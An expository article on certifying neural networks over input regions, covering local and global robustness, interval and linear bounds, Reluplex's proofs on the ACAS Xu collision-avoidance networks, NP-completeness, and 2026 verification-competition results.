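# Certifying a neural network on regions of inputs rather than single inputs

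## What is claimed when a region of inputs is certified

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves on a whole set of inputs at once. A neural network is a function that takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or an aircraft's sensor readings, and outputs other numbers. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which output a score for each class in a fixed list and predict the class with the highest score. Engineers usually test a classifier by running it on thousands of inputs whose right answers they know and counting the mistakes.

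A network with a good test score can still have adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the prediction changes. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe these as simple to make because an attacker can use much the same gradient descent that trained the network. Defences have tended to fail one after another, because each blocks the attacks its designers had in mind and an attacker needs only one that they missed. A certificate is meant to end that cycle for a stated family of attacks by proving that no adversarial example exists anywhere in a given set of inputs.

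Programs that produce such proofs are called verifiers, and since 2020 their developers have compared them in an international competition, VNN-COMP. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the usual form of the property they prove: if the input x lies in a set D_in, then the output f(x) lies in a set D_out. The strength of a certificate and the computation needed to produce it depend almost entirely on the choice of these two sets.

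### Three claims

Here, class(x) is the class the network predicts for input x, y is the right answer, and ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between inputs x and x′. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ⇒ means "implies".

1. The network is right on input x:
 class(x) = y
2. The network is right on every x′ within ε of x:
 ∀x′: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class(x′) = y
3. For every x in a domain D, and every x′ in D within ε of x, the outputs agree:
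 ∀x, x′ ∈ D: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) and f(x′) agree

Running the network once settles claim 1. Claim 2 covers a perturbation ball, the set of all inputs within ε of x, whose shape depends on the distance measure. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives L2, the ordinary straight-line distance, as a common choice for images. Most verification work uses L∞ instead, according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025). The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an L∞ ball with ε = 0.1 contains every image in which each pixel differs from its value in x by at most a tenth of the brightness range, including images in which all the pixels change at once.

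Many papers replace y in claim 2 with class(x). The resulting property, called local robustness, requires only that the prediction stay the same across the ball. The two versions are equivalent when the network classifies x correctly, which is why researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness.

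Claim 3 is global robustness. It has no fixed centre, because both inputs range over D, which is typically a box with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate and can be the entire input space. Definitions of "agree" vary. Requiring the same class for every pair of nearby inputs rules out any classifier that assigns more than one class over D, because some pairs lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, instead require each class's score to differ by less than δ between the two inputs. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, object that the class can change even when the scores change very little. Later definitions require the same class only where the network is confident.

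Claims 2 and 3 differ logically because global robustness compares two runs of the network, neither known in advance. Computer scientists call such a claim a 2-safety property. Katz and colleagues handled it directly, by giving their verifier two copies of the network, one fed x and the other x′, with a constraint tying the inputs together. This doubles the number of neurons the verifier must analyze.

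Izza and Marques-Silva give the example of a classifier that takes one number. Its training data are 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0, and 0.7 and 1.0 in class 1, and a standard software library fits a threshold at about 0.6946. At the input 0.7, this classifier is locally robust for any ε below 0.0054, the distance to the threshold. At 0.6946, it is not locally robust for any ε. Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that any classifier declared locally robust is not so. That conclusion is too strong if the declaration names its inputs, because the proof at 0.7 still holds there. However, robustness at the certified points does not imply robustness at others. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification* describes a weaker form of this inference as common, in which researchers "estimate" global robustness from the balls around a sample of inputs.

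Certifying more balls does not close the gap either. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) point out in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* that finitely many balls cannot practically cover a space with hundreds of dimensions, and that a verifier takes noticeable time on each one.

The literature uses "region" for both kinds of set. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026), an "input region" is formed around one input, as in claim 2. Katz and colleagues write of global robustness "in input region D", as in claim 3. A reader who sees that a network is certified "on a region" therefore has to find out which kind is meant. "Ball" is the safer word for the set around one input, and "domain" for the set over which both inputs range.

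### Why testing cannot establish a claim about a ball

Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 greyscale pixels (28 by 28). If each pixel can stay the same or become one step brighter or darker, one image has 3^784 variants, about 10^374. A computer checking a billion billion variants per second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36. One step is only 1/255 of the brightness range, far less than the ε of 0.3 or 0.4 that researchers often use on MNIST. If the inputs are real numbers, the ball contains infinitely many points.

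Rather than checking every input in a ball, testers usually run an attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a point in the ball and repeatedly steps in the direction that most favours a wrong class, returning to the ball whenever a step leaves it. If it finds no misclassified input, it restarts from another point. A single misclassified input refutes claim 2, but the attack can miss such inputs even when they exist.

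Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built the networks in *SoundnessBench* to test whether verifiers can be trusted, but the networks also show that a ball can withstand strong attacks and still contain a misclassified point. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify one chosen point in each of several balls and to resist attack everywhere else. They then attacked each ball with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, which combines several attack methods. They kept only the 206 planted points that these attacks missed. The networks had between 10 and 75 inputs, far fewer than image classifiers usually have. On two networks where Zhou and colleagues measured the distance, the planted points were on average less than a thousandth of a unit from the decision boundary, so the misclassified region around each was tiny.

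These networks are artificial, and the experiment doesn't estimate how often ordinary training leaves such pockets. But it shows that a very thorough attack can miss a violation inside a ball, even when the network has only ten inputs.

### ReLU networks and activation patterns

Proof is possible because the networks have a simple structure. In each layer, every neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant to get a number z, and applies an activation function to z. The most common activation function in this field is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If z is positive, the neuron is called active and outputs z. Otherwise it is called inactive and outputs 0.

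An activation pattern records whether each neuron in a ReLU network is active or inactive. Once the pattern is fixed, every max disappears and the network reduces to a single linear formula. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that the inputs sharing one pattern form a convex, flat-sided piece of the input space. The network therefore divides its input space into such pieces and applies one linear formula on each. Linear problems are easy for a computer, so the difficulty comes from the number of pieces.

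A neuron is stable over a given ball or domain if it keeps the same state throughout, and unstable if its computed range includes both negative and positive values. Each unstable neuron has two possible states, so n of them allow up to 2^n patterns, or about 10^30 for a hundred neurons. Katz and colleagues note that a solver working through the cases may have to solve 2^n linear problems at worst. The general problem is NP-complete.

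Real networks fall well short of the maximum, at least by some counts. For one hidden layer of m neurons and d inputs, with weights in no special arrangement, Hanin and Rolnick give the exact number of pieces:

C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d)

Here C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of m. When m is much larger than d, the bound is roughly m^d / d!, which is far smaller than 2^m. They prove that the average number of pieces over random weights obeys a bound of the same form in deeper networks of any depth. They also count pieces on flat two-dimensional slices through the input space of networks learning MNIST, and find that the number is about half the square of the number of neurons and changes little during training. For 60 neurons, that is about 1,800 pieces, compared with about 10^18 for 2^60.

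This offers limited reassurance for verification, because a slice has two dimensions and an MNIST image has 784. When a layer has no more neurons than the network has inputs, the same formula gives the full 2^m. Restricting the input to a small ball helps a verifier much more. Katz and colleagues explain that a small neighbourhood lets their solver fix many neurons as active or inactive before case-splitting starts, while a large domain lets it fix fewer. Global robustness is therefore harder to verify, because the verifier handles two copies of the network and more of the neurons in each copy are unstable.

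### Sound, complete and tight

A verifier can report a proof, produce a counterexample, or stop without an answer. It must be sound, meaning that it never reports a false claim as proved. It may also be complete, meaning that, given enough time, it always proves the claim or finds a real counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes ends in what *FAME* (2026) calls a "don't know" state, where the claim is true but the proof fails, so the lack of a certificate is not evidence that the network is vulnerable.

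Incompleteness usually comes from deliberately approximating the network's possible outputs on a ball, because computing them exactly may require going through the activation patterns. The verifier computes a relaxation, a simpler set that contains every output the network can produce on the ball and probably some that it cannot. If the whole relaxation satisfies the claim, so does the network. If some point in it violates the claim, that point may be a spurious counterexample, meaning one that no input in the ball produces. A bound is tighter the less it exceeds the network's true worst case, and tighter bounds leave fewer true claims undecided.

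The claims above describe algorithms, and the programs that implement them can have bugs. Zhou and colleagues ran several leading verifiers on their planted counterexamples. On one network with nine counterexamples, both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, in one of their two modes, reported all nine balls safe. Both tools used a library that, without warning, treated the averaging windows in one type of layer as if they never overlapped or left gaps. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of a third tool, Marabou, also certified balls with known violations, for reasons that remain unknown. On most of the networks, though, no verifier produced a false claim.

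*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls the function with exact real-number parameters the "theoretical" network. A deployed network computes with rounded numbers, so a proof about the theoretical network does not automatically apply to it.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use a running example with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

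f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the domain is a square. One possible claim is that the output never exceeds 2.2 on this square.

A tester might try the corners, where f(0,0) = 0, f(0,1) = 1, f(1,0) = 2 and f(1,1) = 2. The largest value, 2, fits the claim, but these four values alone prove nothing about the points between them. This function does reach its maximum at a corner, because it adds its two neurons with positive weights. A single negative weight can move the maximum away from the corners. For example, ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) is 0 at both ends of the interval from 0 to 1, and 0.5 in the middle.

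The simplest sound method is interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit through the network layer by layer:

| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 0 | 2 |
| x1 − x2 | −1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x1 + x2) | 0 | 2 |
| ReLU(x1 − x2) | 0 | 1 |
| f(x1, x2) | 0 | 3 |

The first neuron is stable because its sum is never negative. The second is unstable. The final upper limit of 3 is valid, but it is more than 2.2, so the verifier has to return "don't know".

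The claim is still true. Only one neuron is unstable, so there are two cases to check. When x1 is at least x2, the second neuron outputs x1 − x2, and the network's output is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2. When x1 is less than x2, the second neuron outputs 0 and the network's output is x1 + x2, which is below 2, so the maximum over both cases is exactly 2.

The extra 1 appears because interval arithmetic adds the two neurons' maxima as if one input could produce both. The first neuron reaches 2 only at the corner (1,1) and the second reaches 1 only at (1,0), so the pair "first neuron 2, second neuron 1" is a spurious counterexample. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a minimal example of this dependency problem. For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0.

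In one two-layer network, plain intervals give an upper bound of 3, although 2 would be valid. The error compounds in deeper networks, as *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains, because each layer starts from the inflated limits of the one before. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) adds that computing the best possible box for a ReLU network is intractable. The advantage of plain intervals is that they need little computation. Bounding every neuron takes about as much computation as running the network four times, according to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022), whereas methods that carry linear formulas instead of numbers take the equivalent of a number of runs that grows with the number of inputs. A more elaborate method also does not always give a tighter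 bound. Athavale and colleagues push a more flexible shape than a box through the same two-layer network and also get an upper bound of 3.

### What a certificate leaves out

A verifier takes the ball or the domain as given, and its proof does not show whether that set contains the inputs that matter. Cullen and colleagues note that the usual distance-based balls are unlikely to cover geometric changes such as rotating or shifting an image, even though a person would barely notice them. Someone also has to choose the centres and the ε, a choice that Katz and colleagues listed as an open problem in 2017.

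A domain has the opposite problem, because it contains too much. Most points in the space of all 784-pixel images look like static. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen define global robustness over meaningless noise as well as meaningful images, because there is generally no formal description of the meaningful ones. A proof over the whole space is then stronger than anyone needs, and a counterexample may be an image that no camera will ever take. In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) try to describe the meaningful inputs with probabilistic programs, which generate inputs using rules and randomness, but the resulting guarantee is statistical rather than absolute.

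A certificate also doesn't establish that the label is correct. Local robustness means only that the label stays constant across the region, and the certificate bounds the distance to what Cullen and colleagues call the "nearest class changing example". They describe a classifier that outputs the same class with the same confidence for every input, which is certified everywhere and mostly wrong. In the laboratory, certified accuracy filters out such cases because the experimenters know the correct labels. Nobody knows them in deployment, where an input may already contain an attacker's changes and the ball around that altered input can still be certified.

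Even claim 2, which includes the right answer y, assumes that y stays the right answer throughout the ball. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this assumption on an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L∞ distance of 0.4. They looked for changes within that distance that would alter what people see, for instance by moving a digit's pixels towards those of the most similar image from another class, and asked human volunteers to label the results. The network agreed with people on 60% of the images from an automated search and 12% of those altered by hand, which is about the rate expected from guessing. It kept the original label, as its certificate guaranteed, on images that had become a different digit.

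An ε of 0.4 is large, and the effect is weaker at smaller values. Hand-made changes altered the human label in 88% of cases at 0.4 and 26% at 0.3. But shrinking the ball solves only part of the problem, because a smaller ball also excludes altered images that people would still read as the original digit. A full solution would need a distance measure that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, and Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

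## A collision-avoidance network with five inputs (ACAS Xu)

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises an unmanned aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then trained neural networks that replace the table and need less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of a prototype of these networks over continuous ranges of situations. Developers of verifiers still test their tools on the same networks.

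### Forty-five networks and ten properties

The system has seven inputs, two of which take only a few values. The previous advisory has five options, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation has nine settings between 0 and 100 seconds. The developers trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 ReLU neurons, and outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score, whereas most classifiers select the class with the highest.

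Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties, each of which pairs a set of flight situations with a required output. Two of them look like this:

| | Property 3 | Property 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder (feet) | 1,500 to 1,800 | 0 to 60,760 |
| Direction of the intruder from own heading (radians) | −0.06 to 0.06 | any |
| Intruder's heading relative to own heading (radians) | 3.10 to π | any |
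| Own speed (feet per second) | at least 980 | 100 to 1,200 |
| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | at least 960 | 0 to 1,200 |
| Required output | "clear of conflict" does not win | neither strong turn wins |
| Networks tested | 42 | 1 |

Property 3 describes an almost head-on encounter at close range. At the speeds it covers, the two aircraft would close the distance between them in less than a second, so "clear of conflict" would be a bad answer. Property 7 allows any direction and heading, and distances up to 10 nautical miles. It applies to the network for aircraft that will stay vertically separated for another 100 seconds and so should not need a strong turn.

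For each box, an engineer describes a kind of encounter, turns the description into limits on the five inputs, and asks for a proof about every encounter within those limits. Unlike a perturbation ball, neither box is centred on a recorded flight or requires a choice of ε.

A property's input limits can be much narrower than its description. Property 5 concerns an intruder that is "near and approaching from the left", but its box allows the intruder's heading to vary by only 0.005 radians, or about 0.3 degrees. Property 3's box excludes some encounters that are almost identical to ones it includes, because headings run from −π to π and a heading just past π becomes a value near −π, outside the box.

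### How Reluplex works

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, searches for a counterexample, an input inside the box that gives a forbidden output. If the search rules out every possibility, the property holds. Everything in the problem is linear except the ReLUs, so Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding numbers that satisfy linear equations and limits, to handle ReLUs as well.

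1. Represent each neuron by two variables, one for its value before the ReLU and one for its value after. Treat them at first as if they were unrelated.
2. Give every variable a starting value of 0. If a variable is outside its limits, move it inside and adjust other variables to keep the equations true. This is the ordinary simplex method.
3. Once all the limits hold, look for a neuron whose two values do not match, and change one of them so that they do. This may push another variable outside its limits, in which case return to step 2.
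4. If the same neuron has needed five repairs, split the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive.
5. If all the limits, equations and ReLUs hold, the current values are a counterexample. If some variable is outside its limits and nothing it depends on can move in the right direction, the current case is impossible. When every case is impossible, the property holds.

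Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x and two hidden neurons. The first neuron receives p = x and outputs p′ = ReLU(p), and the second receives q = −x and outputs q′ = ReLU(q). The network's output is y = p′ + q′. They ask whether an x between 0 and 1 can give a y between 0.5 and 1.

| x | p | p′ | q | q′ | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
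| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y is not p′ + q′ |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | p′ is not ReLU(p) |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | p is not x |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | q is not −x |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

Reluplex finds the answer x = 0.5 without splitting on either neuron. A solver that split first would have started with up to four cases.

Suppose the question were instead whether y can reach 1.5. Since x lies between 0 and 1, p is never negative and q is never positive, so both neurons are stable. Then y equals x and cannot exceed 1. Reluplex derives limits like these throughout the search, and each split tightens them. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons fixed the state of all the others. When two limits contradict each other, Reluplex traces which split caused the contradiction and can undo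 several later splits at once.

### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The best of the others answered three. They then ran Reluplex on the ten properties:

| Property | Situation and requirement | Result | Total hours |
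|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | proved on 42 | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | proved on 42 | 3.5 |
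| 5 | Near intruder from the left: "strong right" | proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | proved | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | violated | 11 |
| 9 | Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | proved | 28 |
| 10 | Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | proved | 5.5 |

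Properties 5 to 10 each concern a single network. In all, Reluplex proved 130 of 171 cases, found violations in 36 and timed out on 5. The runs that finished took about ten days of computing together. Proving property 6 took 548,496 splits, a tiny fraction of the 2^300 (about 10^90) activation patterns that 300 neurons could in principle have.

Katz and colleagues judged the 35 failures of property 2 acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even for a distant intruder, so the property was too strict. The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, because the network's output differed from the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

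Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around five arbitrary inputs to one network. Around one of these inputs, the proof time grew with the size of the region, from 6 seconds for an L∞ distance of 0.01 to 221 seconds for 0.025 and just over four hours for 0.1.

These proofs could be wrong because Reluplex computed with rounded numbers. Exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. Reluplex measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks make the results more trustworthy but do not guarantee soundness.

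### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues argued that the long running times reflect the difficulty of the problem itself, because deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case.

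The best-known NP-complete problem asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a Boolean formula true. The argument turns any such formula into a ReLU network. Each Boolean variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the logical operations become arithmetic:

- "not a" becomes 1 − a
- "a or b" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)
- "and" becomes a sum: with n clauses, the total equals n only if every clause is true

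The formula "(a or b) and (not a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or not b)" can never be true, because each choice of true and false for a and b makes exactly one clause false. The network's total is therefore always 3 when its inputs are 0 or 1. But the network also accepts the numbers in between. At a = b = 0.5 every clause outputs 1 and the total is 4, the same total a solution would give, even though the formula has no solution.

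The encoding therefore needs extra neurons that detect such inputs. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that the detector in the original Reluplex proof failed, because it accepted every number from 0 to 1. Their replacement computes

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

which, for inputs from 0 to 1, is 0 at the two ends and negative everywhere between. If the property also requires this value to be 0 for every input, a counterexample exists exactly when the formula can be true. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would then be a fast solver for all Boolean formulas. The general argument needs clauses with three terms, since formulas with two, like the example, are easy to solve.

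Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which must show that a computer can quickly check the evidence for a counterexample. Katz and colleagues had used the input as the evidence, without showing that it can always be written with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, which makes the rest of the problem linear, so a computer can solve it quickly. The problem is therefore no longer hard in this sense if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit while the rest of the network grows.

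SAT ReLU, a benchmark in the annual verification competition, consists of formulas encoded in this way. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 random formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Half of the formulas can be true. The benchmark is mainly used to catch bugs, since the right answers are known in advance. Four verifiers solved all 100 instances in 2026.

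That result doesn't contradict NP-completeness, which concerns how the worst cases scale as problems grow. NP-completeness implies that no verifier will be fast on every network, unless all NP problems turn out to be easy, but it doesn't identify the hard networks. The proof builds its networks from Boolean formulas, and these have little in common with a network trained on flight data. They need one input for every variable in the formula, while ACAS Xu always has five. By Hanin and Rolnick's counting formula, a single layer of 50 neurons divides a five-dimensional input space into at most about 2.4 million linear pieces, compared with about 10^15 on/off combinations of the neurons.

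However, Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard even for simple networks with one hidden layer and one output, and they consider the conditions for hardness easy to meet in practice. An expanded version of their paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends the result to networks that use only ReLU activations.

Networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe ReluSplitter, a tool that increases the number of unstable neurons in a network without changing the function it computes. Its developers applied it to ACAS Xu and other networks to make old benchmarks hard again.

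### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

Reluplex splits on neurons. Because the network has only five inputs, a verifier can also split the box of flight situations into smaller boxes and bound the output on each. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds, partly because fewer neurons are unstable on them.

Verifiers use heuristics to choose which input's range to cut, because the choice affects how much the limits improve. For the two-input network of Athavale and colleagues, f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), interval arithmetic gave an upper limit of 3 instead of the true 2. Cutting the range of x2 into five equal parts lowers the limit to 2.2 on every strip, which proves that the output never exceeds 2.2. Cutting the range of x1 instead does not lower the overall limit, because the strip next to x1 = 1 still has a limit of 3.

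Input splitting with intervals cannot prove the stronger claim that the output never exceeds 2. With k strips, the upper bound is 2 + 1/k, which approaches 2 but never reaches it. The earlier two-case split on the unstable neuron does prove the claim. Neuron splitting always ends, because there are finitely many neurons and the problem is linear once each is fixed as active or inactive. Input splitting can go on forever when the true worst case exactly equals the limit set by the property.

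The main limit on input splitting is the number of dimensions. In five dimensions, ten cells per axis give 100,000 boxes, which a computer can check quickly. A small 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 inputs, and cutting each axis just once gives 2^3072 boxes, or about 10^925. A verifier doesn't have to cut every axis, but images usually have too many to choose from. The number of neurons doesn't grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

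Current verifiers split inputs, neurons or both. PyRAT, from the French research organisation CEA, splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ones. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits both at once. The developers of α,β-CROWN describe a technique that works with either kind of splitting and discards parts of a box where no counterexample can exist (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

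### The benchmark in 2026

The 2026 competition included 186 ACAS Xu instances, each pairing one property with one network. This is more than in 2017 because the organisers test properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 limit was 116 seconds per instance.

According to the results in Ladner and colleagues, three verifiers solved all 186 instances: α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, a newcomer from Stony Brook University. They proved that the property held in 139 and found violations in 47. The instances aren't labeled by property, but their order and results appear to match the ten properties. If that matching is right, Vibecheck took 8.4 seconds on property 6, which took Reluplex 50 hours, and PyRAT took about 2 seconds on property 9, which took Reluplex 28 hours.

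Verification of property 7 timed out in 2017, but the property is false. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds, so the network sometimes advises a strong turn despite a large vertical separation. Property 7 covers a very large box of inputs, which makes a proof difficult, but refuting it takes only one counterexample.

In the same list, property 2 appears to hold on two of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested, but in 2017 they reported that it held on only one. Rounding errors in Reluplex or a slight difference in how the competition defines the box could explain this.

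Part of the speed-up comes from hardware, since all three verifiers ran on machines with graphics processors. Better bounds and splitting account for much of the rest. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack and then computes bounds without splitting, gives some idea of how much each contributes. It found 38 of the 47 violations but only 54 of the 139 proofs. ACAS Xu is now largely solved as a benchmark for claims about single runs, and the 2026 competition added harder claims that compare two runs.

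### Claims over an entire state space

Most of the ACAS Xu properties cover part of the operating range. Another benchmark in the competition, cersyve, requires a property to hold at every point of a bounded state space. A state is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, that describes a control system at one moment. The networks in cersyve are safety certificates, which mark some states as safe.

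A verifier has to prove two things about each certificate. First, every state that the certificate marks as safe must satisfy the safety constraint, for example that a vehicle is not touching an obstacle. Second, the controller must take the system from any marked state to another marked state. If both hold, a system that starts in a marked state stays safe indefinitely, because every step leads to another marked state. The proof has to cover all marked states, since a single one that fails either condition could make the system unsafe.

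The developers merge the certificate, the controller and a model of the system's motion into one network to make this a standard verification problem. The proof therefore holds for the model, and applies to a physical system only as far as the model is accurate.

The tasks have between two and six dimensions, and the networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters. Of the 12 instances in 2026, the property held in six and was violated in six. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck solved all 12, and α,β-CROWN needed less than three seconds for each. SuperSimple found all six violations but proved none of the six properties that held.

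These claims cover a whole domain, but in one respect they are easier to verify than global robustness. The model determines the second state from the first, so the verifier searches over one state of at most six numbers instead of two inputs.

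## Loose and tight bounds compared on the same image classifiers

When a network has only five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, a verifier can make up for loose bounds by splitting the input box into many small pieces. Image classifiers have hundreds or thousands of inputs, so their verifiers depend much more on how tight the bounds are before any splitting.

The margin of a wrong class is its score minus the right class's score. To certify an image, a verifier computes an upper bound on each wrong class's margin over the whole perturbation ball. If every bound is negative, no input in the ball changes the prediction. MNIST has ten classes, so each image needs nine bounds.

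### Intervals and linear bounds

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, gave an upper bound of 3 on the two-input network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The true maximum is 2. The bound is loose because the method keeps only each neuron's range and discards how the neurons' values depend on each other.

CROWN and DeepPoly bound each neuron with linear formulas instead. Suppose that an unstable neuron's value before the ReLU, z, lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Then, for any slope α from 0 to 1,

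α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over this range. Earlier methods gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN and DeepPoly choose the lower line's slope separately, which gives better results, as Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*.

The verifier works backwards from the output. To find an upper limit, it replaces each ReLU with its upper line where the neuron's coefficient is positive and its lower line where the coefficient is negative. This leaves one linear formula in the inputs, A·x + b. Over an L∞ ball with centre c and radius ε, the largest value of that formula is A·c + b + ε‖A‖₁, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

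In the two-input network, the first neuron is stable and needs no approximation. The second has z = x1 − x2, which runs from −1 to 1, so its upper line is (z + 1)/2. Therefore

f ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5

The right-hand side is at most 2.5. This limit is below 3 because the formula records how each neuron depends on the inputs, so it no longer adds maxima from two different corners of the square. The remaining error comes from the unstable neuron. At the corner (1,1), z is 0 and the ReLU outputs 0, but the line allows 0.5.

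### The triangle linear program

A linear program maximises a linear formula subject to linear inequalities. For an unstable neuron with output a, the inequalities a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) enclose a triangle. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, and this triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph over the range. A solver looks for the worst set of values that satisfies these inequalities for every unstable neuron at once.

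The triangle uses both lower edges, whereas CROWN has to pick one line. For example, 2·ReLU(z) − z equals |z|, so its minimum for z between −1 and 1 is 0. The computed minimum is −1 if the lower line is either 0 or z, but 0 if both edges are used together. A single line with slope ½ would also give 0, and α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes like this. On the two-input network, the triangle's upper limit is still 2.5 because only the upper edge matters there.

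Once the inputs are fixed, each neuron's output can take any value its own triangle allows, regardless of the other neurons' outputs. In a network with hundreds of unstable neurons, the solver can set all of them to their worst values at once.

### Semidefinite and second-order cone programs

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, link the neurons by including their products. They start from an exact description of a ReLU:

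a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a(a − z) = 0

The last condition makes a equal to either 0 or z, and the first two make it the larger of these. Products of two variables make the problem hard, so a semidefinite program replaces each one with a new variable and collects these new variables in a matrix P. If the values came from a real input, P would equal vvᵀ, where v lists the number 1, the inputs and the neurons' outputs. The program requires only that P be positive semidefinite. Every matrix of the form vvᵀ meets this weaker condition, and solvers can handle it.

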